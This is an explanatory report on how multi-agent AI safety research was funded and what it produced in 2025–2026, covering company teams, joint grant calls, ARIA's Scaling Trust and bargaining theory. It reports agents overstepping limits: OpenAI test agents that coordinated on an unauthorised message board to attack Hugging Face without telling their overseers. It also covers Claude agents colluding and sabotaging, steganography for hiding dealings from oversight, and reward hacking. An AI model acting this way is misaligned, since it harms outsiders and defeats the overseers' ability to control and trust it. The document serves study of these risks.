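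The paper explains why a company might pay for outside research. A developer could test its own model thoroughly and still contribute to a dangerous network, because the danger would come from combinations with other developers' agents, which it can't examine alone. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives much the same reasons for the company's part in the $10 million fund: most safety evaluations look at models in isolation, and no single laboratory can solve the problem. The announcement also cites the company's 2025 research as a framework for understanding these interactions. Google probably has a commercial motive as well, since customers may hesitate to let its agents deal with strangers' agents if nobody knows how to make that safe.

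### OpenAI and the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's multi-agent team had a different purpose from the start, which was to improve AI capabilities. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reported that Brown was recruiting for the team when the company's latest model was o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. He called multi-agent work "a path to even better AI reasoning".

The team had few results at first. In June 2025 Brown compared AI systems to cavemen, because they worked in isolation and attempts to make them cooperate had not gone very well. By September 2026 he said that OpenAI was training some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other, and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train", partly because earlier models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents distracted them,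 according to Understanding AI. A second group, the team behind OpenAI's products, also works on "multi-agent coordination", according to the job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Context Research*. In 2020 Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for helpfulness because of this kind of commercial use.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated there, and most of the active ones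 joined the attack, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that none of them alerted OpenAI.

This was a failure of multi-agent safety, but almost the reverse of the one Clifton studied. The agents had one owner and cooperated too readily, against the interests of everyone outside the group, rather than threatening or bargaining with each other as rivals would. The responsible company was also easy to identify, so the incident gives OpenAI a strong reason to supervise its own groups of agents. It gives companies much less reason to study what happens when their agents meet a competitor's.

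No leading company seems to have responded to the attack by announcing staff specifically for multi-agent safety. OpenAI does have an Agent Safety team, which its job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* says works to make severe unintended outcomes from capable agents less likely. The team trains agents on examples drawn from real failures, measures new risks and develops oversight. This work could easily include groups of agents, but the advertisement doesn't mention them. The advertisement is also undated, so it can't show that the team was a response to the attack.

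### Anthropic's red team and its agent organisations

Anthropic's clearest work on multi-agent safety comes from its Frontier Red Team. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job advertisement from March 2026, describes a "small, focused" technical team that studies what advanced systems can do and builds defences. The team planned to focus that year on highly autonomous and self-improving systems, so only some of its members are likely to spend much time on interactions between agents.

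Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The researchers found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. Cooperation between such peers is close to what Dafoe and colleagues called "horizontal" cooperation, which they thought alignment researchers had neglected.

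The team also warned that behavior harmless in one agent could add up to serious problems in a large group. Suppose every firm's purchasing agent orders a component slightly early when it detects others ordering. One agent doing this would cause no harm, but a thousand could cause the shortage that the early orders were meant to prevent, and testing the agents one by one would not reveal the problem.

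Anthropic and the research training programme MATS studied teams of agents with different roles but a common task. Infobae describes 12 simulated tasks, ten in business consulting and two in software development. In every one, the team did better than a single agent on the commercial goal and worse on ethics. In one consulting task, a bank wanted higher margins from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team designed a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

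The division of labour seems to explain much of this. An agent that only calculated financial projections did not consider the purpose of the whole plan. When another agent raised ethical concerns by email, the other agents sometimes ignored the message or left it out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which might suggest that better models will solve the problem without special effort.

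Later results make that less likely. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) also used two software tasks and ten consulting tasks, and found no clear trend as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another. Getting agents to criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help, but appointing one agent to be responsible for the whole system's safety did, as did having a coordinating agent publish safety requirements.

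Both remedies are easy to implement, but they require a single owner who can give one agent authority over the others. The purchasing agents of two rival manufacturers have no common owner, and neither firm would accept a safety lead appointed by the other. Research on one customer's team of agents therefore does little to address the multi-principal problem, though it is still part of multi-agent safety. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to do this research, because customers will be reluctant to buy teams of agents that behave worse than a single agent.

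One of Anthropic's alignment job advertisements includes multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments on "AI Debate", in which two systems argue and a person judges between them. Anthropic would use that work to supervise AI systems, not to study harms that arise between them. Counting the company's job advertisements that mention "multi-agent" would therefore overstate how many of its staff work on multi-agent safety.

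### Meta and Microsoft

Delaney and colleagues left Meta and Microsoft out of their count, although both were large developers of AI. Meta's best-known work in the area came from Facebook AI Research, where Brown worked on systems for poker and Diplomacy before he moved to OpenAI in 2023. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances they are free to break, so an AI system that plays it well has to handle promises, shared interests and betrayal. This makes Diplomacy more relevant to AI conflict research than poker. But the aim was to win games against people, so the work was capability research with possible lessons for safety.

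Microsoft's research with Berkeley was also about performance. The researchers studied when a team of agents can do better than one and found the largest benefits on long tasks where agents can check their progress. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's first trustees, which suggests some senior interest in multi-agent safety but does not show that the company assigned researchers to it.

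### Headcounts and salaries

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published headcounts for their multi-agent research, and there is no good way to estimate them. *Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, which is the closest thing to a headcount for Google DeepMind's safety work, but a researcher can write one paper on a subject and spend the rest of the year on something else. Another rough guide is the foundation's list of trustees, advisers and affiliates in late 2025, which included five people at Google DeepMind and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, two of whom also had university positions. But the list measures interest in cooperative AI more than time spent on it. The person from OpenAI, for example, was Brown, whose work there is mainly on capability.

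Judging by salaries, even a few such people could matter a lot. Anthropic has advertised a post for a senior research scientist in multi-agent work at $500,000 to $850,000 a year, though it is unclear from the title whether the work is on safety or capability. The midpoint of that range is about 12 times the midpoint for the postdoctoral posts that Oxford advertised in February 2026. Two such salaries would have taken all the grant money that the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in 2024.

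A large company could therefore add more to the field by moving five researchers to multi-agent safety than the foundation added with a year of grants. It could also give them computing power and access to unreleased models that few universities have. But the same salaries draw people away from universities, and may be one reason the foundation struggled to find established researchers with projects ready to fund.

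## Joint and government funds for multi-agent safety, 2025 and 2026

On 11 June 2026, four organisations offered outside researchers up to $10 million for work on multi-agent safety. They were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call. The amount is more than four times what the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in grants in 2023. ARIA also has its own programme, Scaling Trust, with nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal securely with each other. Together, these funds add between about $10 million and about $75 million to the field, depending on how much of Scaling Trust counts as safety research.

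### The $10 million call

The partners offered up to $300,000 for exploratory work and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, each lasting one or two years. Universities and other nonprofits anywhere could apply, and companies could take part but not lead, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Applications closed on 8 August. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, but do not appear to have done so by 4 December.

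The full $10 million would fund ten projects at the upper limit of $1 million, or 33 at $300,000. Five at $1 million and 16 at $300,000 would cost $9.8 million. The number could exceed 33 if many applicants ask for less than $300,000, or fall below ten if the partners don't find enough good proposals, since $10 million is a ceiling. Two-thirds of the money would pay 22 to 33 researchers for two years at $100,000 to $150,000 a year each. The rest might well go on computing power, because the partners want experiments with large numbers of advanced agents.

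None of the partners seems to have published its share. Under the terms, a "specific party or parties" will fund each successful project and can add their own conditions, which suggests that the partners may not be pooling the money. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call, limits indirect costs to 10% on projects it funds. It normally makes a series of one-year awards and decides whether to fund each later year after seeing the project's progress. A two-year award of $1 million might therefore commit it to only half that amount.

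Without a breakdown by funder, some money is likely to be counted twice. Any contribution from the Cooperative AI Foundation would probably come from money Macroscopic has already given it, and ARIA may pay its share out of Scaling Trust's budget. Google DeepMind has ties to the foundation's board and to ARIA, where DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, is an external adviser.

### What the four priority areas could pay for

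The partners put *sandboxes and testbeds* first because they think the rest of the research needs realistic environments for comparing methods. A fundable project might build a simulated market where 500 purchasing agents from 50 firms trade for months, with budgets, memories and private messages. Running that many advanced models would be expensive, so the researchers might use smaller models trained to imitate them. They would then have to show that the smaller models behave like the advanced ones in a group as well as alone, and that the simulated market resembles a real one.

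The second area, *the science of agent networks*, covers how a group's behavior follows from its members and their connections. A project might study how faults spread. If each agent that fails causes 0.8 further failures on average, one fault leads to five failures in total, or 1/(1 − 0.8). At 0.95 the total is 20, and above 1 the failures can keep spreading through the network. The partners are particularly interested in such sudden transitions, where a small increase in how much agents depend on each other could turn a minor problem into a crisis. They also want tests for dangerous abilities that only a group has, such as splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each pass a safety filter.

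*Strengthening agent infrastructure* covers the systems that agents use to identify each other, build reputations and make commitments. Suppose a supplier's agent can gain $5,000 by taking a payment and delivering nothing, and a new identity costs it $50. A bad reputation won't deter it, because it can return under another name. Researchers could look for a deposit or identity check that makes cheating unprofitable without keeping out honest newcomers. The partners prefer to strengthen existing standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent, rather than create competing ones. They reason that a standard becomes hard to replace once many agents use it, so it needs to be safe early.

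A project in the fourth area, *oversight and control*, might try to detect price-fixing among suppliers' agents when the monitor can read only some of their messages. Detection is hard because most suppliers are honest. Suppose 100 groups of suppliers out of 10,000 are colluding, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest groups. It will flag 90 guilty groups and 495 innocent ones. Other projects could trace a failure to the agent that started it, or design circuit breakers that slow the agents down when a market becomes unstable.

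### Less about threats than the 2020 agendas

The call is close to what Critch and Krueger wanted in 2020, since almost all of it concerns many people delegating to many AI systems. It has much less in common with Clifton's agenda, which is mainly about threats and bargaining, because the partners are mostly concerned with large populations of deployed agents. Neither threats nor bargaining is a priority area. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which contains the full research agenda, mentions threats only in a phrase about the risks of delegation.

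The closest match is a subsection on commitments, under infrastructure. The partners want ways for agents to bind themselves without an outside enforcer, including commitments that depend on each other. Suppose the two purchasing agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each hand the decision to a small program that the other can read. Each program waits if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise pays. Both wait, and each firm loses $1 million. If one firm substitutes a program that always pays, the other program pays too, and both firms lose $2 million. Neither firm can gain by switching. Because agents could use the same tools to make threats, the partners also ask for features that limit the risks. The same area covers renegotiating agreements and settling disputes when they break down.

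The exclusions limit AI conflict research more than the missing heading does. The partners won't fund purely conceptual work, or classical game theory without a credible way to apply it to agents that use language and tools. They also exclude methods for making an agent more cooperative if researchers test the agent only alone or with one other agent. Much of the work on safe Pareto improvements is conceptual, FOCAL's papers on simulation use simple games, and a threat may involve only two parties. Researchers in all three areas could apply, but they would have to turn their ideas into experiments with realistic groups of agents.

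These rules make sense for a fund that wants usable results within two years. They also correct a weakness in the Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier calls, whose scope many applicants misunderstood. The new call explicitly excludes projects in which AI helps people negotiate, like the Harvard one the foundation funded in 2024. It also excludes solutions that need one owner to control all the agents, such as the appointed safety lead that helped in Jones's experiments. The call fits the definition of multi-agent safety better than most of the foundation's earlier grants did, but it leaves research on the theory of threats dependent on a few small groups.

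### What markets will pay for

The partners expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and want to fund the others. Applicants must identify "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes a commercial solution unlikely. This is a sensible rule for a charity, though it requires predicting what companies will do.

Suppose a $2 million research project would prevent $10 million of losses among 50 firms. If the losses fall equally, each firm saves $200,000 and has no reason to fund the project alone, although together the firms would gain a net $8 million. But if one firm bears 30% of the losses, it saves $3 million and should be willing to pay the full cost itself. A few large companies dominate advanced AI, so they may pay for more shared research than the partners fear. Google's support for the call could be an example.

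When agents fix prices, their owners profit and have no reason to pay for a monitor. The losses fall on customers outside the firms, who are scattered and may not know they are being overcharged. Research on detecting collusion therefore has a strong claim to charitable or public money. Testbeds have a good claim too, because competitors would have to cooperate on them.

Infrastructure has the weakest claim to funding of the four areas. Companies want secure payments and reliable identities, and the cryptocurrency and AI industries have already paid for much of the progress in cryptography and secure hardware. The partners reply that new agent standards tend to put usefulness before security. That is a good reason to fund independent tests of the standards, but a weaker reason to fund features that a company could sell.

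Companies have an incentive to buy agents that can commit first and force a rival to give way, as in the game of Chicken. They have much less reason to pay for commitment methods that make everyone's threats less harmful. The market could therefore produce plenty of commitment technology and still make conflict more dangerous, which is one reason to regret that the call includes so little about threats.

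The partners could check their forecast fairly easily by publishing the subjects of the proposals they reject and counting, in two or three years, how many of those problems companies had worked on anyway.

### Scaling Trust: contracts between agents

ARIA's own programme started from a commercial opportunity. Its thesis, *Scaling Trust* (ARIA, 2026), is that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and enforcing them. For example, nobody drafts a contract over two pence worth of pollution, because the contract would cost far more than that. If agents could negotiate for almost nothing, a delivery van's agent could pay local residents' agents for the pollution before the van entered their street. Another example is a lender that proves it has deleted a customer's financial history after deciding on a loan.

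To make such deals, an agent needs four abilities. Suppose a manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to buy a component without revealing how little stock is left. The agent must first turn this instruction into a precise security policy, then negotiate with the supplier's agent, choose or design a protocol that lets both sides check the deal without seeing each other's secrets, and report back in a form the manufacturer can verify. ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and on choosing and designing protocols. It leaves alignment largely to others and thinks it can make progress on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned".

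ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has a budget of £49.8 million, according to its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026). One track pays for open-source tools, at £200,000 to £2 million per project. Another pays for fundamental research, including three centres at £2 million to £3 million each. The third is the Arena, a competition with an initial prize pool of £8 million, in which some teams' agents deal with each other while other teams try to make those agents break their security policies.

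ARIA published the first version of the thesis in November 2025 and opened its first call for proposals on 10 February 2026. Applicants had six weeks to apply, and successful ones had to sign their grants by 12 June. By early October, ARIA's *Funded projects* named seven tooling projects and described two research teams, but gave no amounts. Under the call's limits, nine awards could total between £1.6 million and £20 million.

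The seven tooling projects are slightly more than the four to six ARIA had planned, but it started with two research teams after expecting at least seven, including the three centres. It probably hadn't filled the centres, since they were still on offer when it opened a rolling call in September. The first applicants to that call were due to hear back on 30 November. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds. Like the two charities, ARIA seems to have found it easier to raise money for this subject than to find researchers to fund.

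The Arena is also late. ARIA's request for a partner to build it, now archived on the *Scaling Trust* funding page, listed a launch date in the third quarter of 2026. By December, the *Scaling Trust* Arena page listed early 2027.

People outside ARIA won't be able to tell for some time how much it has spent on the Scaling Trust programme. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) records £128.5 million of research spending, but the accounts end on 31 March 2026, before the programme's first main awards. They can include little for Scaling Trust beyond preparation and a few exploratory projects.

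### How much of Scaling Trust is safety research

ARIA states in its FAQ for applicants, *Scaling Trust* (ARIA, 2026), that this is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. It calls a path to commercial viability "extremely important", and its measures of success include adoption by industry. When ARIA revised the thesis in February 2026, it removed "AI Game Theory", the part closest to the 2020 agendas, from the core research agenda.

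Most of the work is about security, which overlaps with safety but has a narrower purpose. A secure agent protects its user from being cheated or robbed by the other side. Multi-agent safety also has to protect everyone else from what the two sides agree to do. For example, two suppliers could use cryptography to make a price-fixing deal that neither can break and no regulator can read, and better cryptography would make the result worse for their customers.

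For example, ARIA's thesis lists steganography among the new abilities that could help agents coordinate. Steganography would let agents hide the true nature of their dealings from oversight. Schroeder de Witt's group at Oxford studies it as a danger, and the $10 million call, which ARIA helped to launch, invites proposals for detecting it. Hidden communication has legitimate uses, such as protecting a customer's privacy, but a funder concerned mainly with safety would probably have listed it as a risk first.

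Some of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is still useful for safety. ARIA wants to protect agents from manipulation during negotiations, and it told applicants that it is interested in how the agents in the Arena behave as a group. One of the first tooling projects, Dovetail, is led by Samuele Marro of the Institute for Decentralized AI, which also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier exploratory project for ARIA, in which Marro and his colleagues studied negotiation and contract enforcement between language-model agents that don't trust each other. This is about as close as Scaling Trust gets to research on failed bargaining. Other projects are further from it, including one that embeds watermarks in robots' movements and one that supplies data from automated manufacturing.

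The Arena may be the most valuable part for safety researchers. ARIA plans a physical site in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. This could provide much of the realism that the partners in the $10 million call want from a testbed. But under the rules ARIA proposed in February, agents score points for completing their tasks and keeping to their own security policies, so two agents could do well by colluding against a third unless ARIA adds a penalty for harm to outsiders. The first version of ARIA's thesis, *Scaling Trust*, suggested a profitable, fully autonomous corporation as a possible flagship challenge, which would be an achievement in capability more than in safety.

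A strict count would follow ARIA's own description and include none of the £49.8 million. A generous count might include the whole prize pool and £3 million for a research centre on formal AI security, which would develop ways to prove that agents are secure. That comes to £11 million, or 22% of the budget, which is probably too high because some of the prizes will reward agents for commercial success. The rest of the budget is better described as infrastructure for commerce between agents. It could make that commerce safer, but it should not be counted as funding for multi-agent safety.

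### Other public money

No other public fund opened in 2025 or 2026 seems to make multi-agent risk its main subject. The most obvious candidate is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025. The institute says the project had raised £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards, more than three times the size of the $10 million call. Schmidt Sciences is a backer of both.

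Its grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover fields such as economics, game theory and cryptography, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Theorists whose work is too abstract for the $10 million call might have a better chance here. But the project aims to make AI follow human intent and remain under human control, which is a "vertical" problem in Dafoe and colleagues' terms. Some of the 60 awards may well bear on multi-agent safety, but counting the whole £27 million would overstate the funding for it, as would counting all of Scaling Trust.

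## What the money produced

Most of the money funders offered in 2025 and 2026 has not yet paid for finished research. The results so far come mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the people the foundation supports. They include a growing theory of how to make conflict less harmful, two contests, 30 PhD fellows and a report that may have influenced European rules for AI. AI companies appear to have adopted almost none of this, and the work they have followed up most closely is about single models.

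### A safe Pareto improvement in numbers

The most developed idea from AI conflict research is probably the safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that can't leave any party worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces its formal model with a story about two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who could be a person or an AI agent. By default both countries raise an army, because an armed rival could invade a country without one. Their representatives then either demand the desert or yield it, and if both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

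| Payoffs (first country, second country) | Second demands | Second yields |
|---|---|---|
| First demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has several stable outcomes, so the countries can't be sure what their representatives will do. But they can agree that neither will raise an army. A representative can still demand the desert by sending only the country's leader, and if both do this there is no war, so each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries also instruct their representatives to treat this harmless clash as if it were worth −3, for example by paying them accordingly. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should choose the same way. If they would have gone to war, each country is better off by 4, and otherwise nothing changes.

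The pretended loss of 3 is essential. If the representatives used the true payoffs, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did (1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1). Both would demand it, and each country would get 1. That is much better than war, but a country that expected its rival to yield would reject the agreement, because it would get 1 instead of the 2 it expected without it.

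Both countries can see that the agreement is safe without a forecast, but they can use a forecast to estimate how much it is worth. In one stable pattern, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case out of 16, and each country averages 0.75. The agreement gains each country 4 in those cases, which raises its average to 1.

### How the agreement can fail

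The agreement is no longer safe if it changes how hard the representatives bargain. Suppose the first country's representative realises that a clash is now harmless and always demands the desert, while the second country's representative still demands it a quarter of the time. The first country then averages 1.75 and the second 0.25. The second would have averaged 0.75 without any agreement, so it should have refused.

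In its research agenda on the subject, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions for ruling this out. The first requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. But an agent could meet this condition and still have set its demands too high from the start because it expected the other side to agree. For example, it might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. The second, stricter condition compares its demands with that 50%. The center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

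The agreement also has to bind both sides. A country that disarmed alone would lose 5 if its rival sent an army, and the rival would gain 5. Each country's instructions must therefore apply only if the other gives matching ones, and each must be able to check the other's instructions. AI agents might check by reading each other's programs, but only if their owners allow it.

Two countries that both want an improvement may still disagree about which one to adopt. The first might propose that it peacefully annex the desert whenever both countries demand it, while the second prefers the original version. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whatever improvement its rival wants and usually still gain. This is good advice for a country that mainly fears war, but it gives the rival a reason to ask for the version that suits it best.

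DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, approached these problems through *renegotiation*. Suppose one AI system demands half of a resource, and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Their demands total 130%, so the talks fail. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when the talks fail, each can propose a less destructive fallback, such as a struggle for control without the device, and they adopt it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given in. However, the conditions include assumptions about what agents believe their opponents would do, and a precise way to verify how an opponent's program would have responded to other programs. The center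 is now trying to find out which of these assumptions it can relax.

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a more basic gap. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default, but a party may have a third option that it prefers to both. The first country might announce that it will always demand the desert. If the second believed this and yielded, the first would get 2, more than it averages under the default or the agreement. Safe Pareto improvements can make a clash less harmful, but they don't remove the temptation to commit first.

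### Selling the risk of a crash

Researchers have since looked for improvements that are easier to arrange. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises that the other side can check afterwards from what happened, including promises not to take certain actions. This avoids the need to inspect the promiser's reasoning in advance.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments. Oesterheld still listed Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation, though he had left its laboratory FOCAL for Redwood Research. The paper's most surprising result involves an outsider with no stake in the dispute. In its version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. If only one swerves, the daring driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Every outcome except the crash gives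 the drivers a total of 6, the most available, so neither can gain without hurting the other. They could improve only the crash, but that would make daring less risky, and they might play differently.

Instead, the drivers can first play out the contest on paper and sell a contract that depends on the result. If they crash on paper, they choose a real outcome worth 6 and pay the contract's owner 24. This leaves them with a total of −18, the same as in a real crash, so their incentives don't change. Suppose a buyer expects each driver to dare one time in six. A crash then has a probability of 1 in 36, and the contract is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. If the buyer pays that price, the drivers' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the same as if they could never crash.

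The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out after a bad result. The buyer must have no way to influence the contest, and the drivers must make no other commitments before the sale, learn nothing about each other from the price, and be able to pay 24. This might suit two companies in a dispute over money, but it is much harder to imagine for a war, where the losses include lives and the losing side may have nothing left to pay with.

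Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games for each of seven sizes. Safe Pareto improvements existed substantially more often when the players could pay each other, and the gains were larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could divide the gains in more ways. The experiment is a better guide to which methods are more powerful than to how often real AI systems could use them, because random games are not typical conflicts.

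### Who paid for the theory, and who uses it

FOCAL's founding grants did not pay for the original idea. Oesterheld did some of the early work at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and gave a talk on it in Oxford in 2017. The US National Science Foundation supported the 2021 paper. FOCAL was still new in early 2022, when Carnegie Mellon University announced that Conitzer would lead it. A Future of Life Institute fellowship later funded Oesterheld's part in a follow-up, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025).

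Oesterheld and Conitzer would therefore probably have continued this research without the Cooperative AI Foundation, perhaps more slowly. The center more likely made a difference, because it employed Oesterheld before other funders showed much interest, and its researchers have since worked on the conditions under which agents would accept such agreements. But its early support came before the 2020 agendas, so that support wasn't a result of the money that followed them.

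No AI developer appears to have adopted safe Pareto improvements. The center is still preparing its case for the companies' technical staff, who may know nothing about the theory. In one of its examples, a developer sensibly forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, but a conflict then leaves the system unable to reach any human, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal to deflect a threat. A narrow exception to the rule might solve this with little downside, though a safety team would need to be sure that a misaligned system couldn't abuse it.

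The center also plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out these agreements. Its staff's informal impression is that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. This is one reason not to assume that advanced systems will work out the theory themselves in time.

### Two contests in cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's best-known experimental work is two contests held at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A grant of $134,175 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid for the first, in 2023, which used DeepMind's Melting Pot environments and attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams, according to the foundation. The foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the second, in 2024, which used Concordia and agents built on a language model.

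*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages, and play games such as Chicken on a reality show. In the strike, all the workers gain if enough of them stop work, but each can earn a day's wages by carrying on. Some tests put a submitted agent among unfamiliar agents, where one that cooperates only with copies of itself would do badly. Others put a few unfamiliar agents into a group made up mostly of the submitted agent's copies, where one that is easy to exploit could do badly.

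Participants could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers judged the final agents on 14 new ones. All the agents used the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so a team couldn't win by paying for a more powerful one. Participants wrote only the surrounding program, which gave the model memory, calculations and instructions.

In its accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports 878 submissions from 197 participants, of which 15 beat the best baseline agent. Participants made more than four submissions each on average, so many were probably earlier versions of the same agent, and 15 out of 878 is a poor measure of the success rate. Only 25 teams submitted agents for the analysis by Smith and colleagues, who found five that were significantly better than a standard "rational agent". The two counts may use different baselines, and some of the 15 may have won by margins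 too small to rule out luck. Five is the safer estimate of how many teams made real progress.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents to those scenarios instead of teaching them to cooperate in general.

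The scores are already a poor guide to current systems, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024. The method may stay useful longer, since researchers can run the same tests on newer models. But a high score wouldn't necessarily mean that an agent is safe. Persuasion was the ability that most distinguished the best agents from the rational agent, and it can help an agent manipulate its partners as well as help two villages form an alliance.

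The contest would probably not have been held on this scale without the foundation. Concordia would still have existed, because Google DeepMind built it. When the company released a second version in August 2025, it was continuing its own work rather than adopting an outside result. There is no sign that Google DeepMind or any other company uses the contest's scores to decide whether a model is safe to release.

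### Smaller studies and the work on single models

One of the foundation's smallest grants, £10,000 to University College London in 2023, paid for work on *opponent shaping*, which means choosing actions partly for what they will teach other agents. Suppose the two purchasing agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma meet every week for ten weeks. The first waits in week one, then copies whatever the second did the week before. If the second always pays, its firm loses nothing in week one and $2 million in each of the other nine weeks, or $18 million in total. If it always waits, its firm loses only $10 million, so an agent that learns from its losses has good reason to start waiting.

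The London researchers tested existing methods against new kinds of learners and in new environments, then extended them to more complex games. The foundation also mentions a version of the Melting Pot scenarios that needs less computing power, but describes it as independent work, so it shouldn't count as a result of the grant. The grant was small enough that the researchers might have found the money elsewhere.

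A larger grant, €172,000 to the University of Bonn, supported research on when agents in large *public goods games* learn to cooperate without their designers intending it. In a simple version of such a game, ten players each have £10, and the organiser doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among all ten. Each pound contributed returns only 20p to the player who gave it, so each player always does better by keeping the money. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with £20 instead of £10. By the end of 2024 the project had a paper forthcoming in *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. The results could help prevent harmful cooperation as well as encourage useful cooperation. For example, suppliers' agents might learn to keep prices high together without being instructed to.

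The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Mia Taylor a grant in 2025 for research on spite, a topic closer to Clifton's agenda. Taylor left the Center on Long-Term Risk that August, and the center had published no results from the research by the time of its annual review.

The center's best-known recent research is about emergent misalignment, in which a single model becomes malicious. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff helped discover the effect and then worked on a paper showing that it can arise from training examples of *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. A case study found the effect even when the training examples contained no misaligned behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up research.

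Center staff also led work on *inoculation prompting*, which involves instructing a model to show an unwanted behavior during training so that it is less likely to show it unprompted later. Anthropic found that the method prevented reward hacking and the wider misalignment that can result. This is the clearest case of an AI developer taking up an idea from either charity, but some of Anthropic's work was done at the same time as the center's, so the company might well have found the method on its own. The research may reduce the risk of a malicious AI system, which matters a great deal to the center, but it does little to explain how two systems with different owners could avoid conflict.

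### Surveys and careers

The foundation's summer school had 46 attendees in 2024, and 74% (34 people, if everyone answered) said it made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most attendees were students who had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, so many would probably have entered the field or a neighbouring one anyway. People also tend to feel enthusiastic after four days with others who share their interests. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what attendees did next, though it is reasonable evidence that they enjoyed the event and found it useful.

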